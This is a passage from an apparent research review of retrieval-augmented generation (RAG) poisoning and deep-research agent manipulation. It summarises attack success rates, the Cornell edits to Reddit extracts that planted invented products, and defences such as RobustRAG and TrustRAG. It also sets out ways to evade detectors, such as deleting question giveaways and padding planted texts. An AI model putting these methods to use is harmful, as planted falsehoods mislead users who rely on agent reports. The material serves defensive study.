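The finding on k appears to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that the attack became less successful as k grew beyond five. The results probably differ because the experiments started from different values of k. In the earlier experiment, the search step already found nearly all the planted texts at k = 5, so a larger k added almost only genuine ones. Raising k from two to five can let in a planted text that just missed the top two.

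The choice of model had the largest average effect on attack success. Success was 17 points higher with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Graph search lowered attack success by 14 points and embedding search lowered it by 7. But graph search helped much more on the MS MARCO collection than on the HotpotQA collection, so an operator can't assume that a method that performed well in one test will protect a different source.

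Pereira and colleagues also gave some systems a second database containing the same documents. This lowered attack success by about 4 points, while planting false texts in the second database as well raised it by about 6 points. A backup source therefore helps only if the manipulator hasn't reached it too, so an operator who refreshes both databases from the same poisoned encyclopedia gets no added protection.

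Many systems also re-rank what they find. A second model reads the question together with each retrieved passage, scores how well the passage answers it, and passes on only the best few. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that this step, combined with cutting documents into short pieces, defeated most of the older attacks. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The rates for two newer attacks fell from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%. Cutting the documents separated parts of the planted text that worked only together, and the re-ranking model scored passages higher when they made sense on their own.

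However, the same researchers built an attack that accounted for both steps, and it succeeded 92% of the time in the same test and at least 88% across three collections and six models. In their main setting, they assumed the attacker had open models similar to those in the target system, which a casual manipulator might not have. Cutting and re-ranking are therefore useful against crude or outdated attacks, but an operator should not count on them against someone who knows the system uses them.

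Pereira and colleagues found that passage length barely mattered, but they compared passages of 512 and 768 tokens, or roughly 2,000 and 3,000 characters at about four characters per English token. Nie and colleagues used much shorter pieces, of 128 to 512 characters. Pieces as short as 128 characters, or about 20 words, would also often separate a legal rule from its exceptions.

### Rival manipulators

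All the experiments so far had one attacker per question. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the questions most worth poisoning will attract several attackers, as when rival parties want different answers during an election. They built PoisonArena, a benchmark in which two or more attackers plant texts for different wrong answers to the same question. The benchmark rotates the wrong answers among the attackers so that no attacker has the advantage of an easier falsehood.

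| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, knowing the search model | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, not knowing it | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |

PoisonedRAG lost mainly at the search step. The version without knowledge of the search model had an F1 score of 0.97 when it ran alone, but only 0.10 when it competed with other attacks, because their texts displaced its own in the results. GASLITE's F1 score stayed above 0.99. AdvDecoding was much weaker than this version of PoisonedRAG when each ran alone, but beat it when they competed.

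To rank the attacks, Chen and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate the strength of competitors from their wins and losses. Each attack has a strength θ, and the probability that attack A beats attack B is

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and that of the weaker PoisonedRAG is −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of winning.

Each attacker's success rate can fall without making users any safer. If two equally strong attackers together controlled every answer, each would succeed half the time and the user would never get the correct answer. PoisonArena's success rates help predict whether a particular attacker will succeed, but researchers would also need to report how often the system still answered correctly to show whether users are misled.

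### Models that abstain and models that repeat

Once a planted text reaches the model, the result depends heavily on which model reads it. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, ran five attacks against six models on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Their main subject is tracing a wrong answer back to the planted words, but they first recorded how each model responded. These are the results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, in the version that does not know the search model:

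| Model | Repeated a planted answer | Abstained | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 49% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 93% | under 1% |

Across all five attacks and both collections, GPT-5-mini abstained in 88% to 97% of cases and repeated a planted answer in 3% to 10%. The models that repeated planted answers most often were open and small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and most were older, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

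GPT-5-mini avoided the falsehood but seldom gave the right answer. A correct answer would fall in the last column, which never exceeded 2% for this model. This outcome is good for a user who then opens the statute, but it also serves a manipulator who only wants to stop people from finding the answer. Three of the attacks in the 13-attack benchmark have this aim, and they made GPT-4o-mini refuse to answer 59% to 87% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions.

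Attack success varies less among models that rarely abstain. Zhang and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions against ten models, and success ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0. They single out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as markedly more resistant, most clearly when the planted text contained an instruction. Those attacks worked 65% of the time against Claude and 83% to 94% against the others. PoisonedRAG, which plants false information, worked 56% of the time against Claude, about the same as against GPT-4o. Training a model to ignore commands in documents evidently does not teach it to doubt the documents' claims.

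### Applying the results to safety and policy sources

None of these collections was about AI safety or policy, and the experiments start with the planted text already in place. For a real source, the chance of getting it there has to be included:

overall success = P(the text gets in and stays) × attack success rate

If reviewers keep out 95 of every 100 planted entries, an attack that works 90% of the time once its entry is in the collection works 4.5% of the time overall. An outsider's chance of adding a document should be close to zero for an official repository such as GovInfo. It is much higher for a wiki, or for a community collection whose maintainers approve contributions quickly. This calculation leaves out that a manipulator can try again after a rejection.

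A curated source may be more vulnerable than the test collections once a false text gets in. The experiments add false texts but leave the correct ones in place, whereas a covert edit to the only entry on a law replaces the true version with a false one. Careful curators also tend to keep one entry per law and delete duplicates. This makes the source easier to maintain, but it removes the repetition that cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 3%. An operator could restore some of that repetition by storing the official text of each law next to its summary, provided that different people control the two.

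The results should carry over best to questions that, like those in the experiments, have one short answer a program can check, such as which office receives an incident report or when a law takes effect. When an agent is asked a question without such an answer, such as whether a law is working, a planted text could make the reply more favourable to one side without adding any particular phrase to it. The usual attack success rate would not measure this change.

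The experiments also treat every text that the researchers did not plant as trustworthy. But policies change over time, so genuine documents in a real collection contradict one another, as the 2025 RAISE bill and the current statute do. A model that abstained whenever its sources disagreed would be of little use with such a collection, and one that learned to tolerate disagreement might accept a planted text as another version of the law. Dates and version numbers would help the model choose between documents, as long as the manipulator couldn't change those too.

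PoisonArena's argument about rival attackers fits large policy disputes. An industry group and a campaign group might both try to influence what agents report about a major AI bill, and each would weaken the other's efforts. But a minor clause, such as one on which companies are exempt from audits, may interest only the companies concerned, so the results with a single attacker are a better guide for questions about it.

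The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so current ones may well resist more of the attacks. How much that would help with policy depends on why a model resists. If GPT-5-mini abstained because the planted answers contradicted what it had learned in training, it would lose that protection on a law amended after its training ended. If it abstained because it is cautious about documents in general, the protection should extend to such laws. Researchers could test this by altering entries in a private copy of a policy database, covering laws from before and after the model's training cutoff, and comparing how often the model repeats the false version in each group.

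## Experiments on agents that research the open web

In 2026, Tingwei Zhang, Hal Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech showed that planting text on one page can be enough to reach an agent that researches the open web. Such an agent writes its own search terms and may run dozens of searches for a single report. A manipulator can't see those searches in advance, but different questions on a topic lead agents back to the same few pages. Some of these pages are user-generated content, which the public can write to, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads.

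### Different questions, the same pages

The Cornell researchers started with 230 questions and had a language model rephrase each one ten times. They then sampled 11 topics, containing 176 questions, from the resulting pool of 4,334. The topics included cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software, finding a dating app and buying cryptocurrency. The researchers had picked subjects that people often consult online communities about and where manipulation could do harm or make money, so their results don't describe web searches in general.

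The experiments ran the questions through three open deep-research systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When no content had been planted, user-generated content made up 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages were on Reddit.

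The researchers then counted the editable pages that a system retrieved for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM had 163 of these recurring pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. Each system had recurring pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same product-comparison video for all 11 questions on the video's topic. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single edit to one of them could reach both systems.

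A model's rephrasings are probably more alike than questions from different people, so pages would recur more often in the experiment than in normal use. A later test with questions from real posts suggests this matters.

### One altered page

The researchers considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web, so they simulated the edits with software that sat between each agent and the search engine. For each system and topic, they chose the editable page that had come up most often in the earlier runs. Whenever the agent retrieved that page, the software added about 13 words to the end of the page's extract in the search results, recommending an invented product or service.

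The systems normally see only an extract of a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks simple programs from fetching full threads. The extracts were about 25 words long before the addition, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page.

The attack succeeded if the finished report mentioned the invented name. No report did so unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the success rate again depends on exposure. For Co-STORM, it was

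P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure) = 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%

| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned it, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

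Co-STORM was the most likely to mention the invented name once it had retrieved the altered page. It adds every extract to its notes, and it cited the page every time it retrieved it. STORM simulates conversations from several points of view, and a participant can pass over the planted text. OmniThink compares the retrieved text with each section of the report and keeps only the three pieces closest in meaning, which often left the planted text out. That step would protect less against a false statement that closely matched the section in meaning.

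The attack nevertheless had its highest overall success rate against STORM. STORM retrieved about 28 different pages per question, compared with 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink, so it came across the altered page more often. Searching more pages can therefore increase the danger if a system does little to check what it finds.

Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the success rate to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. In another test, the researchers altered every page that an agent retrieved from one community. STORM's rate rose to 51%. OmniThink came across altered text in 86% of runs but often discarded it, and its rate fell to 20%.

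The researchers also gave the systems whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up at most 4% of everything a system retrieved. When exposed to it, the systems still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of reports. The range was 42% to 62% in the matching test with extracts, which also used three altered pages per topic. Reading the full thread lowered each system's rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, although the planted text was ten times as long as in the extract test.

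The success measure favors the attacker, because it would count a report that mentioned the invented product only to question it. However, the researchers always put the planted text at the end, where a system is most likely to cut it off.

### Topics that resisted

The planted text had little effect on topics where agents relied on authoritative sites. On weight-loss supplements, the systems found at most one recurring editable page, and none retrieved an altered one. The researchers suggest that health authorities' pages dominate the results on that topic. On cancelling an internet contract, the number of recurring pages ranged from 8 for OmniThink to 48 for STORM.

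The topic also affected how often the systems repeated false content they had retrieved. STORM never mentioned the invented cryptocurrency, and the other two systems mentioned it in 22% and 30% of the cases where they had retrieved the altered page. For an invented roadside assistance company, the rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The researchers guess that an unknown cryptocurrency looks suspicious to a model, while one more local breakdown service looks ordinary. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is large.

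### Supplements and real attempts

The researchers then tried a riskier subject with more realistic questions. They adapted 460 questions from posts in Reddit communities about supplements, keeping only those on compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved it for 99 of the questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports:

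21.5% × 46.5% = 10%

The second term is close to Co-STORM's earlier 50.6%, so nearly all of the drop from 31% to 10% comes from lower exposure, which the researchers attribute to the questions being more varied. A manipulator could probably expect a rate closer to 10% on a broad subject and closer to 31% on a narrow one.

Companies already appear to be trying this. In 2026, the moderators of a Reddit community about biohacking (using supplements and experimental drugs to improve health or lifespan) banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the community to influence AI search engines, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

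One of the moderators later described a suspected case in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A seemingly ordinary user posted screenshots from a health app and asked for advice about cholesterol, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator believed that the app's makers had staged the thread and used bots to write some of the comments. Both articles are evidence of attempts, but neither establishes that an AI system repeated the promotion.

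The Cornell study did not measure how long planted text would survive on a real site. Its success rates apply only if the text stays up, and Wikipedia's patrollers and Reddit's moderators would remove some of it. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators have a hard job because a planted restaurant tip looks like a genuine one and they can't ban people from recommending restaurants. Reddit responded that it had 20 years of experience detecting manipulated content and would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human.

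### Defences the researchers tested

The simplest defence is to stop agents from reading editable sites. The researchers blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and put all 176 questions to Co-STORM again. The system retrieved about two fewer pages per question and did not search for replacements. A second model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

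The researchers warn that such grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and depend very little on which sources it used. A report without any first-hand accounts could read just as smoothly but be less useful. The block also misses editable sites that are not on the list. And it would cut an agent off from Wikipedia altogether, which is a serious loss on subjects that Wikipedia covers well.

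Another defence is to filter what the agent reads. Some earlier attacks used garbled strings of words, which a filter could remove because they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts them poorly. The researchers tried three tests of this kind on 300 extracts with planted text and 300 genuine ones. They scored each test by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random planted extract as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

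All three tests scored below 0.68. The planted text was slightly more fluent than what people write on Reddit, so a filter that removed text with high perplexity would have tended to discard genuine posts and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't solve the problem, since at a score of 0.68 it would still get about one comparison in three wrong.

An operator could instead use a language model to judge each extract. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if the model judged only user-generated content. They did not test how many planted extracts it would catch.

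Finally, they checked whether manipulation shows in the finished report. They used embeddings to compare each manipulated report with the clean report on the same question. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the system. Clean reports on different questions within a topic were less similar, at 0.72 to 0.80. A manipulated report therefore doesn't stand out from the normal variation within its topic.

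This comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have set a stricter standard, but an operator rarely has a clean report to compare with anyway.

### Newer models

Triedman put the attack's success rate at 20% to 40% in Indicator's *How to Poison AI Research Agents*. Those rates come from three open systems running on an old, small model. Other experiments suggest that newer models are still easy to mislead once they have read a false document, though none of them repeats the Cornell design.

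Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes tests on two open models from OpenAI. When the researchers put a planted document directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. When they placed one such document per question among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the rate for the larger model was 22.9%. If that model was equally easy to sway in both tests, it came across the planted document on about 29% of questions (22.9 / 80). As in the Cornell study, the main obstacle to the attack was getting the agent to see the planted document.

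The Salesforce questions were so hard that the larger model answered only 22% of them correctly before anyone planted a false answer. It therefore seldom had a correct answer to weigh against the false one. *DRNOISE* (2026) avoids this problem by using 100 questions that most of the tested models could usually answer. The researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer and left all the genuine evidence in place. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96% to 26%.

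The models did so badly partly because of the test's design. No genuine document stated the answer, so an agent had to work it out by combining several records, while the false summary gave an answer outright. Agents often retrieved genuine records and still deferred to the false summary. Many legal questions have this structure. To determine whether a law covers a particular company, for example, an agent may have to combine the law's definitions with facts about the company's models and revenue, but it could instead rely on a page that simply says "exempt".

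Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open deep-research systems with three recent Chinese models. The systems adopted the false conclusion of a single misleading document in 55% of reports on average, and in none without one. Adding up to four more documents made little difference, but timing mattered much more. With three documents, the rate was about 40% when the agent received them before starting its research and 86% when it received them just before writing the report. Doing research after receiving the documents evidently gave the agent a chance to find better information.

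The false documents succeeded 61% of the time when written as research papers, but only 38% of the time when written as forum posts. The Cornell researchers mostly altered Reddit pages, so they were using one of the less persuasive formats. False text may be harder to plant in a source that looks scholarly or official, but it is likely to sway more agents once it is there.

Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five different models identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also ran the research agents that accepted the false conclusions. They could recognise a falsehood when that was their only task, but often did not during a long research job.

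### Commercial agents

The Cornell researchers did not attack any commercial agent, because they would have had to publish the planted text on the live web. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem with Google's Gemini Deep Research, which accepts documents from its user, by supplying the false documents directly and leaving web search on. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. When the three documents appeared to come from institutions with little authority, the rate was only 8%.

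These figures don't measure how well an attack through the web would work, because the agent was certain to receive the documents and had some reason to trust files its own user had supplied. But the fall from 54% to 8% shows that who published a document affects how Gemini responds to it, which should make text planted on a forum less effective.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer investigation broadcast on television in March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The case shows that the attack can work on public chatbots, but not how often it does.

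Bi and colleagues tested ten agents on invented brands in a closed copy of the web. Agents that could search repeatedly recommended the brands less often than systems given all the material at once, but they were no better overall at recognising the false evidence. Recognition got worse as the planted pages offered more apparent corroboration, such as certificates and user feedback. Extra searching can therefore protect an agent when it finds independent evidence, but it can also expose the agent to more of the planted material.

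The Cornell researchers could at least count what commercial agents cited for the 176 questions. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157), but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's deep-research agent (3 of 748). Gemini cited one video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times. On these topics, a manipulator would have far more opportunities with Gemini. Citations give only a minimum for exposure, though, because OpenAI's agent may read editable pages without citing them.

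Despite the low figure for OpenAI, its products do cite editable sources on some subjects. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a study of AI search across subjects such as music, sport and business, found that OpenAI's search product cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries. Google's AI Overviews cited Wikipedia for 28% and Reddit for 7%. In another audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of citations, and Reddit had 1.6%. The percentages aren't comparable, because the first study counts queries and the second counts citations, but in both of them Wikipedia matters more than the Cornell topics would suggest, since those include subjects that few people look up in an encyclopedia, such as cancelling an internet contract.

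### Sources cited for political questions

The closest evidence on policy comes from two studies of the sources that AI search systems cite when asked about political parties. Both sort publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to get text onto their sites. Platforms and self-owned sites are the easiest, because anyone can post there without an editor. News organisations and companies are harder, and universities and governments are harder still. The studies count a party's own website separately.

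In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,200 answers from three systems in September 2025. In answers about American political parties, 31% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's citations came from the category of sources that is easiest to poison. For Japanese parties, the share was 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) repeated the exercise in May 2026, with 3,861 answers about where 13 political parties stood on matters such as economic regulation and welfare. GPT-5 now took at most 0.1% of its citations from the easiest category in either country, and relied mostly on the parties' own sites. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% from that category for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones. The questions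 and the version of Gemini differed between the two studies, so the lower figures may not reflect better protection.

A citation doesn't show how much a source contributed to an answer. For Japanese parties, the easiest category provided 17% of Gemini's citations but supported about 10% of the text in its answers. The wording of the answers was usually closer to the parties' own sites than to these sources.

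Mochizuki and colleagues also varied the user's profile among a progressive, a conservative and someone with no knowledge of politics. The profile made almost no difference to the kinds of sources cited, and the choice of party mattered far more. For the Republicans, the ruling party in the United States, the party's own site provided about 1% of Claude's and Gemini's citations and 10% of GPT-5's. For the other American parties, the parties' own sites provided about 20% of Claude's and Gemini's citations and 87% of GPT-5's.

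The researchers' conclusion that ruling parties are more exposed to poisoning seems too broad, because three of the four other American parties are small and the press seldom covers them. The Democrats' own site also had a low share in the 2025 study, so the pattern may have more to do with a party's size than with whether it is in power. And much of what replaced the Republicans' own site was news coverage, which an outsider can't simply edit.

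Both studies measured how often a manipulator would have an opportunity, which for these questions was almost never with GPT-5 and fairly often with Gemini. Neither study looked for planted text or tested whether it would work.

A question about a party's position is like many questions about AI policy, such as what a company or campaign group thinks of a bill. The organisation usually states its view on its website, and an agent that goes there first is hard to mislead with a forum post. An agent asked whether a company keeps its safety promises can't rely on the company's site in the same way. It needs outside accounts, and some of the most detailed may be in forum threads and community wikis. The invented roadside service also seems a better guide to such questions than the invented cryptocurrency, because another report of a missed safety test would seem ordinary.

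## Detecting planted text before the agent answers

An operator can check search results for planted text before the model reads them. Perplexity filters did poorly against the Cornell researchers' planted text, and blocking editable sites would also cut agents off from Wikipedia. Other methods check for unusual word choice, disagreement between documents, or documents that are too similar. If planted text gets through, tracing tools can help the operator find the text that caused a wrong answer.

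### Scoring each document

A document filter takes the question and one retrieved document, computes a score, and discards the document if the score crosses a threshold. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a filter called FilterRAG. A small language model first answers the question from that document alone. The filter then measures how much of the document consists of words related to the question or to that answer:

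density = occurrences of related words / number of different words in the document

PoisonedRAG's texts tend to have a high density because each has to match the question and lead the model to the attacker's answer within a few sentences. Genuine passages usually cover other things too. FilterRAG discards documents whose density is above a threshold and gives the model the best k of the rest. If the threshold is too high, planted texts get through, and if it is too low, the filter discards genuine ones. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, avoids having to choose a threshold by training a classifier on labelled examples, using density, perplexity and other measures.

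Density depends on how a text is written and doesn't measure whether it is true. A good registry entry that states the RAISE Act's reporting deadline in two sentences would score high, much like a planted text. Covertly changing one number in a long article would hardly alter its score.

Even an accurate filter will mostly raise false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a collection of a million pages:

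poisoned pages flagged = 100 × 95% = 95

genuine pages flagged = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Only about 1 in 106 alarms is correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 genuine pages.

Alarms are more likely to be right after the search step, because manipulators write planted text to match particular questions. If one of the ten passages retrieved for a targeted question is planted, about 91% of the same detector's alarms will be right. But the operator doesn't know which questions manipulators have targeted, and every alarm on the other questions is false. With ten passages per question, the detector would discard at least one genuine passage on about 10% of questions (1 − 0.99^10). This does little harm if other passages say the same thing, but in a policy database with one entry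 per law, the discarded passage could be the only one with the answer.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG limits how much influence any one document can have. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, explain it first for multiple-choice questions. The system retrieves k passages, asks the model to answer from each passage on its own, and returns the answer with the most votes. A planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others, so it controls only one vote. If the votes on the left come only from the genuine passages, the result is safe whenever

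votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

Suppose that k = 10 and the question is which state body receives incident reports under the RAISE Act. If two passages are planted and the eight genuine ones are correct, the correct answer wins by 8 votes to 2. With five planted passages the vote is tied, and with six the correct answer loses by 4 votes to 6. As long as the planted passages remain a limited minority of those retrieved, the guarantee holds whatever they say, even if the manipulator knows exactly how the system works. This is an advantage because new attacks often defeat older defences.

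The correct answer's lead shrinks when genuine passages disagree. If three of the eight describe the 2025 bill and name the attorney general, the correct answer leads by only 5 to 3. Two planted passages that also name the attorney general would produce a tie.

Votes are harder to count when the model writes its answers freely, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone.

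Xiang and colleagues tested the system with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and ten Google results per question. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, it answered 81% correctly when nothing was planted, and was guaranteed to answer at least 71% correctly whatever one planted passage said. For short written answers, the figures were 71% and 38%. These guarantees describe the worst case, and real attacks did less damage. For example, the system cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on the written answers from 80% to 15%. The guarantee weakened as more passages were planted, and disappeared when five of the ten were planted.

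Reducing everything to keywords loses detail, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 comparisons for ten documents. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The main model reads the full documents in that set and writes the answer.

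Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are planted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance that a planted document ends up in the chosen set shrinks rapidly as k grows. With a perfect checker, the method would work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted.

In one test, they put an injected instruction in one of ten documents and asked GPT-4o-mini questions from Natural Questions:

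| Share of correct answers | Nothing planted | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The difference was larger when the model wrote short biographies, which another model graded out of 100. With a planted document in tenth place, the biographies scored 10 without a defence, 61 with RobustRAG and 79 with ReliabilityRAG.

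ReliabilityRAG lost about six points when the planted document ranked first, but less than one point when it ranked tenth. Shen and colleagues expect manipulators to have trouble reaching the top because search engines have spent decades keeping manipulated pages down. That is reasonable for web search, but a curated collection that ranks passages only by their similarity to the question has no such protection. It would be better to rank documents by how much the collection's operator trusts their sources.

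Both methods have trouble with questions that require combining several passages, such as whether a law covers a particular company. A model shown only one of those passages would have to say that it doesn't know, and both methods discard such answers. A single planted page that said "exempt" could then supply the only remaining answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and suggest breaking harder ones into parts.

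Generating the separate answers also takes time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. A deep-research agent that ran 30 searches with ten results each would have to generate 300 separate answers for one report.

Voting doesn't help against biased coverage if the campaign supplies most of the passages. If one campaign wrote 40 of the 50 passages on a bill, as in the earlier example, it will supply about eight of the ten retrieved, and its view will win by about 8 votes to 2. The vote can even make the answer worse, because RobustRAG could drop the keywords from the two dissenting passages before the model writes its answer. Without the defense, the model would read those passages and might mention them.

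ReliabilityRAG may find nothing to remove, because accurate passages can mislead without contradicting anything. For example, twelve true reports about Alder's incidents don't contradict two true reports about Birch's. A vote also counts ten passages the same way whether they come from ten independent sources or from one.

### Grouping similar documents

A manipulator who plants several texts for one question often produces them with the same model and for the same purpose, so the texts tend to be alike. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to detect them. It converts the retrieved documents into embeddings, splits them into two groups by similarity, and removes a group whose documents are suspiciously similar. It also checks for shared wording to avoid removing a group that contains one planted document among genuine ones.

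In a second stage, the model writes down what it remembers about the question and compares this with the remaining documents. It discards documents that conflict with the rest, then answers from its memory or from the documents, whichever seems more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and varied the share of retrieved documents that were planted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

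| Share planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, grouping only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Voting and grouping have nearly opposite weaknesses. RobustRAG did worse as the number of planted documents grew. Grouping did worst at 20%, where there was only one planted document and so no group to find, but the second stage made up for this.

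However, the second stage relies heavily on information the model learned in training. When every retrieved document was planted, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from the model's training. Llama could answer 70% of the questions without any documents. If a legislature amended a law after the model was trained, the model would have learned the old version, and the second stage might discard the only correct document.

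*SeCon-RAG* (2025) groups the whole collection at an earlier stage and removes documents very close to the centre of their group. This could be a problem for reference sources because they contain many legitimate near-copies, such as successive versions of a bill or registry entries that follow a template. A covert edit to a single page, however, creates no new group.

### How benchmarks flatter the detectors

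Researchers have reported near-perfect detection for many filters. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that much of this success comes from how the planted texts were built. PoisonedRAG's code begins each planted text with the target question, word for word. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can do very well just by detecting the question.

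A review of 21 published evaluations of defences found that eight used planted texts that contained the question, and five others had a different giveaway, such as length or repetition. In one of those five, every genuine passage was 100 words long and the planted ones were mostly between 119 and 162, so word count alone separated them almost perfectly. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate for the setting in which the defence would actually run.

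Kumar and Sahaym then tested ten defences on four collections of general, medical, financial and legal documents. For the general collection, they took PoisonedRAG's planted texts and deleted only the question at the start of each. The search step still retrieved 93% of the shortened texts for their target questions.

This small change made RAGuard much less effective. RAGuard is a filter that compares how predictable the two halves of a document are and checks how closely the document matches the question. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks planted texts above genuine ones, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The share of planted texts it missed rose from 19% to 76%, while it wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine documents in both cases.

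For comparison, the researchers built a crude detector that did little more than check whether a document contained the question. It missed none of the original planted texts and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of genuine documents, outperforming RAGuard. When the planted texts no longer contained the question, it missed 88% of them.

In the medical collection, the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones, so a detector that only counted words made no mistakes. Padding the planted texts to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words raised the share that TrustRAG's grouping stage missed from 0% to 83%.

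With the padding, a filter that the researchers had trained themselves still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted texts. This is possible because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. For example, if planted texts score 0.9 in testing and genuine ones score 0.1, the operator might set the threshold at 0.5. If later planted texts score 0.3, they will still rank above every genuine document, so the AUROC will be a perfect 1 even though the filter lets all of them through.

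Lowering the threshold helped, but at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine documents, the filter still missed 32% of the planted ones. With ten genuine passages per question, the filter would remove at least one of them on about 40% of questions at that setting.

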